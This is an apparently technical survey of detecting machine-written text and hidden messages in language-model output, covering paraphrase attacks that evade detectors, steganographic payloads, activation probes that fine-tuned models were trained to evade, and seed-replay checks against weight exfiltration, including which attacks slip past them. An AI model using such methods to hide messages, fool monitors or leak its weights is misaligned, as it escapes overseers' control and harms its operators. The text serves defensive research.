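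People who tune a model privately seldom publish its weights, so a detector may have only the base version. *PhantomHunter* found that the token probabilities of tuned models stayed similar to those of their base model. It suggests training a detector on the features common to each model family, so that it can recognize text from tuned versions that were not in its training data.

### How similar the two kinds of text can become

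If machine and human text become similar enough, better scoring can't improve detection beyond a certain point. *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates this limit from the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

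The limit follows in two steps. A detector flags some set of texts, and by definition the share of machine texts in that set can exceed the share of human texts by at most TV. A detector with a false-positive rate of x can therefore catch at most x + TV of the machine texts, and never more than all of them. Averaging this maximum over every x from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 or catch more than 21% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as language models get better at imitating people, so that even the best detector will eventually do little better than guessing.

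Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample. A detector given n independent texts from the same source can count how many fall into the set on which the human and machine distributions differ most. The expected count differs between the two sources by n × TV, while random variation in the count grows only with the square root of n. As long as TV is above zero, the difference will exceed the random variation once n is large enough. With a TV of 0.2, about 230 texts are enough to keep both error rates at or below roughly 1%. With a TV of 0.1, it takes four times as many.

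The two results are compatible because one limits what a detector can infer from a single text, while the other shows how evidence accumulates over many. The disagreement is about which situation is realistic. The reply assumes independent texts that all have the same source, which isn't true of a student who uses a chatbot for one essay in ten. It also assumes the detector has accurate information about where the distributions differ, and a rough model of human writing doesn't provide that.

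Experiments support both the reply and these qualifications. Rivera Soto and colleagues built a paraphraser that imitates a particular person's style and is also trained to avoid detection. On single Reddit comments, it evaded all nine detectors they tried. When they averaged each detector's scores over several comments from the same source, models tuned to evade Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with five samples, mainly through StyleDetect, while the style-imitating paraphraser stayed undetected up to about 50. On blog posts, which were unlike its training data, the paraphraser became detectable with five.

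Nicks and colleagues instead made each text longer. Doubling the length from about 120 tokens raised the RoBERTa-large classifier's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on text from the original Llama-2, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on text from the version trained against the classifier. Chakraborty and colleagues' result applies only to an ideal detector, so this doesn't refute it.

The limit also shows how different two kinds of text must be for a detector to reach a given AUROC. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055 on StealthRL's output, so reversing its verdicts would give 0.945, which requires a TV of at least 0.67. StealthRL's text is therefore still very different from human writing. The four detectors missed it because they tested for the wrong difference, not because they had reached the theoretical limit. Reversing the verdicts would not be a lasting defense, because an attacker could aim for ordinary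 human scores instead of extreme ones.

### Searching a provider's past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defense that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. The company that runs a language model stores all of its outputs and searches them for one with nearly the same meaning as the text being tested. Paraphrasing changes the words but is supposed to preserve the meaning, so the search should still find the original. With a database of 15 million outputs, the method detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

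Retrieval is narrower than most detectors because it checks only whether this company's model produced an earlier version of the text. It can't find text from another company's model or a privately run open model, so it would miss text from most of the tuned models in these experiments. The company also has to store its users' outputs, and short or factual answers may match text that people wrote independently. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing weakened retrieval too. The loss of meaning in StealthRL's texts might also make them harder to match, although Ranganath and Ramesh did not test this.

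### Training detectors on paraphrased text

A detector can also be trained on paraphrases. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes one such system, RADAR, in which a detector and a paraphraser train against each other. In Shill and Nandi's tests, DIPPER barely affected RADAR, lowering its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.86 and the share of AI texts it caught from 24% to 21%. But RADAR caught few texts even without paraphrasing, and it flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, so its stability under paraphrasing does not make it safe to use on short answers.

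*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) introduces a method that learns style from paraphrases. It trains a network to help a language model recover a human text from its machine paraphrase. A second network, fixed during training, supplies the meaning, so the first has to learn what the paraphrase changed, which is mostly style. To detect text from a particular model, the method compares a text's style with that of a few known examples from that model.

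With five examples, the new method scored 96 on a measure that considers only false-positive rates up to 1%, and on which guessing scores about 50. Binoculars, which needs no examples, scored 69. DIPPER's paraphrases lowered the new method's accuracy, but much less when the known examples included some paraphrased text. The method therefore works best against a paraphraser whose output is included in the examples.

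To keep the attacker from controlling the wording, Shill and Nandi used Fast-DetectGPT to score five new paraphrases of each text instead of the text itself. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on the original machine texts, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on texts that DIPPER had already rewritten. The new wording mostly reflected the paraphraser, so human and machine texts became more alike.

Other detectors rely on features that paraphrasing shouldn't change. Tian and colleagues extracted the sequence of events from each text and measured how unlikely it was under a small model trained only on event sequences from human-written text. On film synopses, the AUROC was 0.99 both before and after they paraphrased 40% of the sentences. Creanga and Dinu did much worse with a simplified version that used verbs instead of events. Mistral's rewriting changed most of the verbs, and the best AUROC on any type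 of unaltered text was 0.58. The approach's success therefore depends on recognizing the same event in different words, and perhaps also on the text telling a story.

Nicks and colleagues doubt that any of these improvements can last, because a model can be trained to evade each new detector. Providers could make such training harder by giving only trusted users access to a detector, or by returning a yes or no instead of a score. Both measures would also make detectors less useful to honest users. A teacher who receives only a "yes" can't tell a borderline case from a clear one, and needs to know the difference before accusing a student.

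## Looking for hidden messages with perplexity

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message, called the payload, inside an output that looks ordinary. The standard illustration is a 1984 puzzle in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. They have to hide the plan in letters about something else, because the warden would stop any letter he couldn't understand, including an encrypted one. AI agents that negotiate or share work could end up in a similar position, since a person or another model may monitor their messages. A model that someone has tampered with could also leak a password from its prompt through the wording of its public answers.

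A model wrote the text whether or not it carries a payload, so the detector must determine whether the model's ordinary sampling process chose the words. Likelihood could reveal this, because a payload may require words that the model would seldom have picked. In the three-word example from the first section, if the payload alone determined each word, A, B and C would appear equally often. Excess surprise would then be well above zero, and a detector with the source model and the prompt would easily catch this crude code.

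### Cachin's definition of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the detector's task as a choice between two hypotheses: the output is ordinary, or it contains a payload. The security of a scheme depends on the relative entropy between the two kinds of output:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

P_C(x) is the probability of the text x among ordinary outputs, and P_S(x) is its probability among outputs with a payload. Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the previous section. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the crude code above, it is 0.30 nats per word.

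Relative entropy limits every test, because it can't increase when a detector reduces a text to a yes or a no. If it is 0.01 nats for a whole text, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary outputs can flag at most about 3% of outputs with a payload. If it is zero, the two shares must be equal, and the detector does no better than guessing. These limits apply to perplexity, Binoculars and any trained classifier, since they all use only the text. More text doesn't help when the relative entropy is zero, because the argument that enough samples will eventually expose machine writing requires some difference between the two distributions.

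*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) documents schemes that achieve this. The limit does not apply to evidence from outside the text, such as a rerun of the model with the same random seed, the recipient's behavior, or the model's activations.

Passing a perplexity test is much weaker evidence that a text contains no payload than zero relative entropy would be. Very different distributions can have the same perplexity, like those of the model and the writer in the first section who never used word B. A perplexity test can therefore miss a payload that a better test of the same text would find.

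### Does a payload make a text more complex?

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, argues that hiding a payload always has a measurable cost. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If a model rewrites a text M₁ as M₂ to carry a payload P while keeping the meaning, the claimed bound is

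K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A random payload of 1,000 bits would thus add nearly 1,000 bits of complexity.

The proof assumes that the two texts have the same "semantic load", meaning that a program can reconstruct either text from a description S of their shared meaning with only a fixed number of extra bits. But anyone who can reconstruct M₂ from S can also extract the payload from M₂, so S must already contain the payload. A later step assumes that the payload is independent of this shared meaning. Both assumptions can hold only if the payload is no longer than some fixed constant, but the bound is supposed to cover longer payloads.

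Ordinary language can carry a hidden message because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. If a sentence has 1,024 acceptable wordings, the choice among them can carry 10 bits, but reconstructing the chosen wording from the meaning takes 10 extra bits. The proof's assumption rules out this freedom of wording.

The proof still fails if S is read more loosely. S could then contain both texts, so any two texts would count as having the same meaning. The proof also depends on recovering M₁ from M₂, which would no longer be possible in general. A rewriter could replace a long, elaborate text with a short one that carries the payload, and the complexity would fall. Shportko acknowledges that the definition idealizes a fuzzy notion of equivalence, but the assumptions contradict each other, and defining meaning more precisely would not fix that.

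The step from complexity to perplexity is also weak. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko uses a language model's surprise as a substitute. A model can compress a text to roughly its total surprise in bits, which gives an upper limit on the text's complexity, but complexity can increase without raising that limit. To connect complexity and surprise, Shportko assumes that the model's average surprise is close to the complexity per token for every text. The digits of pi are a counterexample. A short program can print any number of them, but a language model that hasn't memorized them has high surprise on each new digit.

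Even a valid bound would be hard to use for monitoring. It compares a rewritten text with its original, which the monitor usually doesn't have. Ordinary texts vary widely in complexity, so a payload could raise a text's complexity without making the text unusual.

### The Binoculars experiment

Shportko tested the prediction on 300 short texts made from sentences in *The Three-Body Problem*, a science fiction novel. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence to hint at one of eight colours, so each sentence encoded three bits. In the paper's example, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort" to suggest red. Another model identified the right colour for 95.7% of the sentences.

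The encoded texts had an average Binoculars score of 1.649, which fell to 1.338 after a model paraphrased them. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷), but with 300 pairs, even a small difference can produce a very low p-value. The average difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, and only 63% of the pairs moved in the predicted direction. Individual scores ranged from 0.38 to 14.65. If they were normally distributed, the AUROC for telling encoded texts from paraphrased ones would be about 0.59.

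The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the payload, because Shportko compared the encoded texts with paraphrases of them, not with the original sentences. A chat model's paraphrase may lower the Binoculars score of any unusual text, with or without a payload. Paraphrasing also didn't remove the payload completely, since the decoding model still identified the right colour for 54.8% of the sentences, compared with 12.5% by chance. A better control would have had Claude rewrite the original sentences in the same way but without hinting at a colour.

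The texts were poorly suited to Binoculars. They were one to six sentences long, and Shportko and Verbitsky had found that Binoculars scores hardly separate human from machine writing at 32 tokens. Shportko also drew the sentences independently, so neighbouring ones often had no connection, which would make the texts surprising even without a payload.

Some codes probably raise the score. Shportko cites an earlier experiment in which acrostics, where the first letters of sentences spell out a message, had an effect of 2.23 standard deviations. A large effect is plausible because an acrostic often forces an unnatural word at the start of a sentence, but we can infer little from it about codes that leave the model more choice.

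### A test with clean controls

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, compared encoded outputs with clean outputs from the same models. They point out that a method that can tell human from machine text may not work here, because a model wrote both kinds of text. Their main test used 104 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a clean version and with payloads hidden in different ways. One code restricted the choice of almost every token and carried about one bit per token. The other replaced a few words with synonyms and carried one to four bits in total.

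The detector was a simple classifier trained on examples of these codes and tested on new topics. It combined 17 measurements, mostly perplexity and related statistics from two smaller models. Its AUROC was 0.986 for the code that affected almost every token and 0.725 for the synonym code. Adding measures of meaning and of the differences between the two scoring models barely improved on the basic probability statistics.

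Dimgba and Williams also had a model rewrite the flagged texts to destroy any payload. The table shows how often this prevented full recovery of the message. Each count is out of 104.

| Texts rewritten | Every-token code stopped | Synonym code stopped | Clean texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Those flagged at a sensitive threshold | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| Those flagged at a strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 1 |

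Rewriting worked against both codes, so most failures came from missed detections. At the strict threshold, the detector caught about half the texts with the first code, despite an AUROC near 1, and almost none with the second. The sensitive threshold stopped many more messages but altered a third of the texts without hidden messages.

If payloads were rare, most flags would be false alarms, even for the first code. If one output in 1,000 contained the code, only about 5% of the flags at the strict threshold would be correct. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm among 104 clean texts.

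### When ordinary output is not a fixed reference

Cachin's definition compares output carrying a payload with ordinary output, but a monitor may not know what ordinary output looks like. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, consider an institution that runs an open model on its own servers, unaware that someone has fine-tuned the model to leak secrets from its prompts. The institution could compare the model's outputs with the original model's, but harmless fine-tuning also changes perplexity and relative entropy, so a change in either doesn't show that a payload is present. In most of their tests, the changes caused by the hidden code stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

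They also calculate how small the change could be in theory. In their example, a model carries 10 bits per token with a relative entropy of only 0.026 nats. This figure is too low because it assumes that the token needed to encode the payload is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3. With 10 bits per token, each token has to come from one of 1,024 groups, and the required group would seldom contain such a likely token. The argument about fine-tuning does not depend on this figure, because a detector still has to distinguish one kind of fine-tuning from another.

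A model's written reasoning presents the same difficulty. Researchers can't collect a reference set of innocent reasoning without first knowing which examples contain hidden content. Reasoning also varies between models and training methods, and odd wording may be a harmless result of training.

### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, look for hidden content in its effect on readers. A useful payload should help a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't. The test gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model, called the sentinel, and measures how much it improves each one's performance on a chosen task. If I is a reader's score with the text minus its score without it, then

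steganographic gap = I_receiver − I_sentinel

normalized gap = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 30 percentage points, and the normalized gap is 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit is available only to the receiver. (These numbers are invented.)

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. Each model could act as both sender and receiver, since its own written reasoning helped it reach an answer. For the model with the largest set of codewords, this reasoning raised accuracy by 52 points. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned no codewords, 0.29 when it knew half of them, and about zero when it was an identical model.

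The measure also distinguishes a private code from an indirect style that anyone can read. In another experiment, a model learned to write loan summaries in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. It then used the summaries to decide on the loans. An untrained version of the model predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model did (88%), and the summaries helped it more. The gap was therefore not positive, even though the tone carried information that the summaries did not state.

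The choice of task can change the result. Anwar and colleagues applied a simple letter-substitution cipher to reasoning about maths problems. The cipher left the numbers readable, so the sentinel could still find the answers and the gap was close to zero. The gap was large when the task was to detect remarks in which the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested, because the cipher scrambled the words in those remarks. An auditor may miss a payload by testing the wrong task or by testing before the receiver uses the payload.

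A gap can also appear without any hidden message if the receiver is more capable than the sentinel. Testing several strong sentinels helps rule this out. Conversely, a hidden message could produce no gap if the receiver deliberately performs badly or if the researchers' prompts fail to bring out its ability to decode the text.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that models can fail to decode a hidden message that is present in a text. They asked three current models to hide messages in 7,200 responses, then checked the texts with fixed extraction rules. In 168 cases, the rules recovered a message that the decoding model had missed. On one set of 158 encoded texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A reader's failure to gain from a text is therefore weak evidence that the text contains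 no hidden message.

Recovering a hidden message can be misleading too. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the changed version only four times. It may have filled in a plausible word instead of reading every character.

In principle, the gap can reveal a payload even when the relative entropy is zero, because the test uses the receiver's behavior as well as the text. The experiments don't demonstrate this, since they used ciphers, codewords and tone, which all visibly change the text. The test requires access to a receiver that knows the code and a safe way to replay the text to it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a later variant that instead compares how the partner and an outsider react when someone rewords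 the message.

### Reading a fine-tuned model's activations

An institution that has the suspected model itself can look for the payload before it reaches the text. A model that encodes a secret from its prompt has to represent that secret internally while it writes. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas tested for this with linear probes, simple statistical models that predict something from a network's activations. When the researchers knew the code, their probes on the final layer predicted 95% to 100% of the payload's bits in most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the original models. But anyone who knows the code could also decode the text directly, so a probe is more useful if it works without the code.

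Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, studied such probes on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each had been fine-tuned to leak a four-character secret from its prompt. The test has four steps:

1. Put known secrets into a large set of prompts and record the model's activations as it answers.
2. Train a probe to predict a numerical representation of each secret from the activations.
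3. Measure how closely its predictions match the true representations on examples it has not seen.
4. Repeat with the original model, and flag the suspected one if its secrets are easier to read at every layer tested.

The researchers used a linear probe and a small neural network, each with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The linear probe missed only Qwen3-14B and the neural network missed only Llama-3.1-8B, so together they flagged all five models. Counting a flag from either one as a detection could raise the combined false-positive rate above 5%.

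The researchers then trained the five models to make the secrets harder to read from their activations. Neither probe flagged any of the models afterwards, although this training used only the linear probe. Westphal and colleagues argue that the models had mixed the secret with incidental features of the prompt's wording, so a probe could no longer read it separately. If so, prompts with nearly identical wording should make the secret readable again.

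To test this, they replaced varied prompts with requests that followed one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and differed only in the task. As the share of these prompts increased, the secrets became easier to read from the altered models than from the originals. With enough of these prompts, both probes could again detect all five models. The models still encoded their secrets accurately on these prompts, so the change had not simply disabled the code.

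The main weakness is that the researchers based the false-positive rate on repeated tests of the original models, not on models with harmless fine-tuning. Training a model to copy names or reference numbers accurately, for example, might also make those details easier to read from its activations. The 5% rate therefore doesn't show how often the test would flag an innocent fine-tuned model. Perplexity also fails to distinguish harmless fine-tuning from fine-tuning that hides messages.

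The probes also require the model's weights and a good guess about what kind of secret it might leak. They test whether a model tends to leak secrets, not whether a particular text contains one. If someone inserts the code by altering only the sampler that picks the model's words, the weights will contain no sign of it.

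## Replaying a model's sampling to expose hidden messages

Replay verification can expose a message that someone hid by overriding a few of the sampler's choices, even if perplexity and a probe of the model's activations both look normal. A trusted verifier uses the same model, prompt and random seed to work out which token the sampler should have produced at each position. The verifier can then check whether each token is the one the sampler had to produce, not only whether it was likely, so the limit on text-only tests doesn't apply.

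### How a seed determines the next token

A computer uses a random seed to generate a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who has it can repeat a sampler's choices. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain, most modern serving software turns these numbers into tokens by Gumbel-max sampling, which has four steps:

1. Compute the logarithm of each token's probability.
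2. Use the seed to draw a noise value for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.
3. Multiply the noise by the temperature and add it to the log-probability.
4. Output the token with the highest total.

Suppose the model gives three words the usual probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise values of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4:

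| Next word | Probability | Log-probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.3567 | 0.1 | −0.2567 |
| B | 0.2 | −1.6094 | 1.5 | −0.1094 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.3026 | 0.4 | −1.9026 |

The sampler picks word B by a margin of 0.147. A server that returned word A instead would pass a perplexity test, since A is the most probable word and has a surprisal of only 0.36 nats. It would still fail the replay, because the sampler must output B with this seed.

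Across many seeds, each word is still chosen as often as its probability requires. A Gumbel noise value equals −log E, where E is a random waiting time with an average of 1. The total for a word with probability p is therefore −log(E/p), so the word with the shortest waiting time E/p has the highest total. Dividing by p gives more probable words shorter waiting times on average, and each word's chance of having the shortest is exactly p, so B is chosen for 20% of seeds. To a reader without the seed, the output looks like any other sample from the model.

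The verifier gives the model the prompt and the served answer together and finds the winning token at each position, given the tokens the server returned before it. If the verifier generated a new answer instead, the two answers would continue from different contexts after one mismatch. Checking the served answer is often three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the model can process all the positions in parallel.

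### Why honest replays sometimes disagree

Even an honest server's output doesn't always match the replay. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of addition depends on the graphics processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Mixture-of-experts models use only some parts of the network for each token, and a tiny difference can change which parts. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input, at temperature 0, produced 80 different outputs.

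These errors matter mainly when the two highest totals are nearly tied. If the noise for word B had been 1.36 instead of 1.5, B would have led A by only 0.007, and a small rounding error could have reversed the order. When Karvonen and colleagues ran honest replays, over 98% of tokens matched. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

Special software can remove the variation if the server and the verifier use the same hardware and program. A single mismatch would then show that something had gone wrong. But providers often run a mixture of processors and programs, so a practical test has to tolerate some mismatches.

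### Scoring the mismatches

Token-DiFR, the test that Karvonen and colleagues propose, measures how far the served token was from winning:

score = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₛ + T·gₛ)

Here ℓᵢ is the verifier's log-probability for token i, gᵢ is that token's noise, T is the temperature and s is the served token. The score is zero when the served token is the winner. In the example above, a server that returned word A would score 0.147. If the sampler's settings should have excluded the served token, the score is infinite, so the verifier caps it.

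The model and the hardware affect how suspicious a score of 0.147 is. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed honest output from Llama 3.1 8B on the same type of processor, about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12. In one honest set-up with a different processor, one token in 100 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored above 0.61. The verifier therefore averages the score over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

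Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on servers with the wrong settings, not on hidden messages. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected a wrong seed with an AUROC of 0.9999 from 100 tokens. It also detected 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce computing costs, with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the verifier had to accept honest output from several hardware set-ups, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 gave an AUROC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change.

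Using the seed can reveal differences that a test of surprise misses. In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized Llama model until its text had the same average surprise as the original model's. A detector based on surprise then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still worked. A given seed allows almost no choice of tokens, even though many different texts can have the right average surprise.

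A provider can also send a compressed record of the model's activations, which the verifier compares with its own. This method, Activation-DiFR, doesn't need the seed and detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It can't expose a hidden message, though, because a matching record doesn't prove that the model's sampler chose the words. A dishonest provider could choose any text, run the correct model on it and record activations that match perfectly.

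### Checking which model an API serves

Someone who only wants to know whether a provider is running the advertised model can do without the seed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of a provider's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. Their test estimates a distance between the two sources, the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

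The answers y and y′ come from the trusted copy, and z and z′ come from the provider. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the sources are identical, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source, so the distance is zero. In the three-word example, two words drawn from the model match 54% of the time. If the provider used all three words equally often, its words would match each other 33% of the time, and would match the model's words equally often. The distance would be 0.54 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.33, or 0.21.

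The test detected quantized and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-positive rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. The providers may have changed their systems since then, so the count is weak evidence about current services.

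This kind of test shows which model wrote the text, but it can miss tampering with the sampler. A server that hides a message without changing the overall distribution of its answers will pass the test.

At temperature 0, a user can replay a provider's answers without a seed, because the noise disappears from the formula and the sampler should always choose the most probable token. Users can therefore check any provider of a public model without the provider's help, as the 2026 conference version of *DiFR* points out. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. One scored close to the full-precision model, and another scored close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged further, but two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score therefore doesn't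 necessarily mean that the service is worse. A dishonest provider could also behave correctly at temperature 0 and cheat on all other requests.

### Limiting how fast a model's weights can leak

The main reason to replay a model's sampling is to protect its weights. An attacker who has taken over a server could send the weights to an accomplice a few bits at a time, hidden in ordinary answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* notes that weights, unlike most secrets, are very large files, and suggests limiting how much data can leave the servers. A provider can't block answers entirely, because it has to send them to its users, but replay verification can make the theft much slower.

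Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, build on a replay scheme from November 2025 that puts an upper limit on such leaks. The earlier scheme checks a random sample of a provider's traffic and makes several assumptions about security:

- The verifier runs on a computer that the attacker has not compromised.
- A secure log records every prompt, answer and seed, and the attacker cannot change it.
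- The attacker cannot predict or influence which answers the verifier will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seeds. Otherwise, the choice of seed could itself carry a message, and every answer would still pass the replay.
- Each answer belongs to a real request, and the attacker has no other way to send information, such as varying the time between tokens.

These conditions are hard to meet. An attacker who takes over the main servers might also reach the logs, so the provider has to protect them separately. The verifier needs relatively few random checks. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one such answer, though the verifier still has to recognize the hidden data.

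For each position, the scheme estimates how likely ordinary numerical errors are to produce each token with the recorded seed, and counts the tokens likely enough to be accepted. If n tokens are acceptable, the attacker can send at most log₂ n bits at that position, however they encode the data. If 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens, allowing one bit each, and the rest had only one, allowing none, the limit would average 0.02 bits per token.

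The scheme labels a token that fails "suspicious" if it was among the model's most probable choices before the noise, and "dangerous" if it was not. With a cutoff at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits. A dangerous one could be anything in the vocabulary, so it counts for about 16 bits.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method limits a leak to less than 0.5% of the information the tokens could theoretically carry, while labelling fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. A leak that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

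The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who uses the whole vocabulary freely, which would produce gibberish that a perplexity test could catch. Fluent text carries much less hidden data because the model is nearly certain of many of its words. The fastest leak in the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues carried 0.18 bits per token, compared with a limit of 0.08 under replay (0.5% of 16 bits). Replay would therefore slow a careful attacker by much less than 200 times. However, the limit is calculated for an attacker who knows exactly which tokens will pass and uses all of them, so a real leak would probably be slower.

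The false-positive rate is also higher for whole answers than for single tokens. If each honest token has an independent 0.01% chance of failing, about 5% of 500-token answers contain at least one failure. Among 250 such answers, at least one failure is almost certain. A provider that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token would therefore soon investigate an honest server. The 2025 scheme does not specify how to combine results from many tokens and answers.

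### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this problem with a test that a provider can run indefinitely. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

For each answer, the test records whether the server returned a wrong token at a position where the seed had a clear winner. It is limited to these positions because honest mismatches become much rarer as the winner's lead over the runner-up grows. They occurred at 10% to 40% of the closest ties and at fewer than 0.1% of the positions with the widest leads. Recording whether an answer contains any mismatch at all would be almost useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contain at least one, depending on the model.

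The test uses seven thresholds for the lead, from zero to a little over two. In the three-word example, word B leads by 0.147. A server that returned word A would therefore pass the three lowest thresholds and count as a mismatch for each of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect honest answers while the server is known to be secure. Use half of them to set the thresholds.
2. Use the other half to estimate how often an honest answer contains a mismatch above each threshold. Take a cautious upper estimate, q.
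3. Start the evidence for each threshold at 1. After every new answer, multiply it by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Average the evidence over the seven thresholds, and raise an alarm if the average reaches 200.

The number λ controls how strongly the test reacts to each new answer. The test calculates λ from earlier answers only, and sets it to zero unless the mismatch rate among them exceeds q.

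Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest and 10% of its answers have a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If an attack raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 60%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.75 per answer, and the evidence for this threshold passes 200 after about seven answers. (These numbers are invented.)

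The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200, or 0.5%. This holds no matter how often the provider checks the quantity. Another 0.5% covers the possibility that the honest answers in step 2 gave too low an estimate, which brings the total to 1%.

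Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models, each with a simulated attacker who didn't know the seed and one who did. Without the seed, an attacker can't tell which token the sampler should pick, so some of the changes fall where that token has a clear lead. An attacker who knows the seed can limit changes to near-ties, where honest servers also make mistakes. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks caught within 250 answers when the attacker knew the seed, at leakage rates of about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token.

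| Model | Honest tokens that fail the replay | Median answers before alarm, secret seed | Attacks caught, known seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

When the seed was secret, the test caught every attack and raised no false alarms on honest answers. Each result comes from 1,000 sequences, but the researchers drew them all from the same 250 answers, so they aren't 1,000 independent trials.

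Part of this success may be due to speed, since the attacks without the seed also leaked more data per token, between 0.10 and 0.18 bits. But knowing the seed matters too, because an attacker needs it to avoid clear winners. A provider can keep the seed secret by running the sampler on a separate, protected system. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server.

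When the attacker knew the seed, the results depended on how noisy the honest replays were. The test missed nearly all attacks on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers had more mismatches, including some where the winner had a wide lead. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

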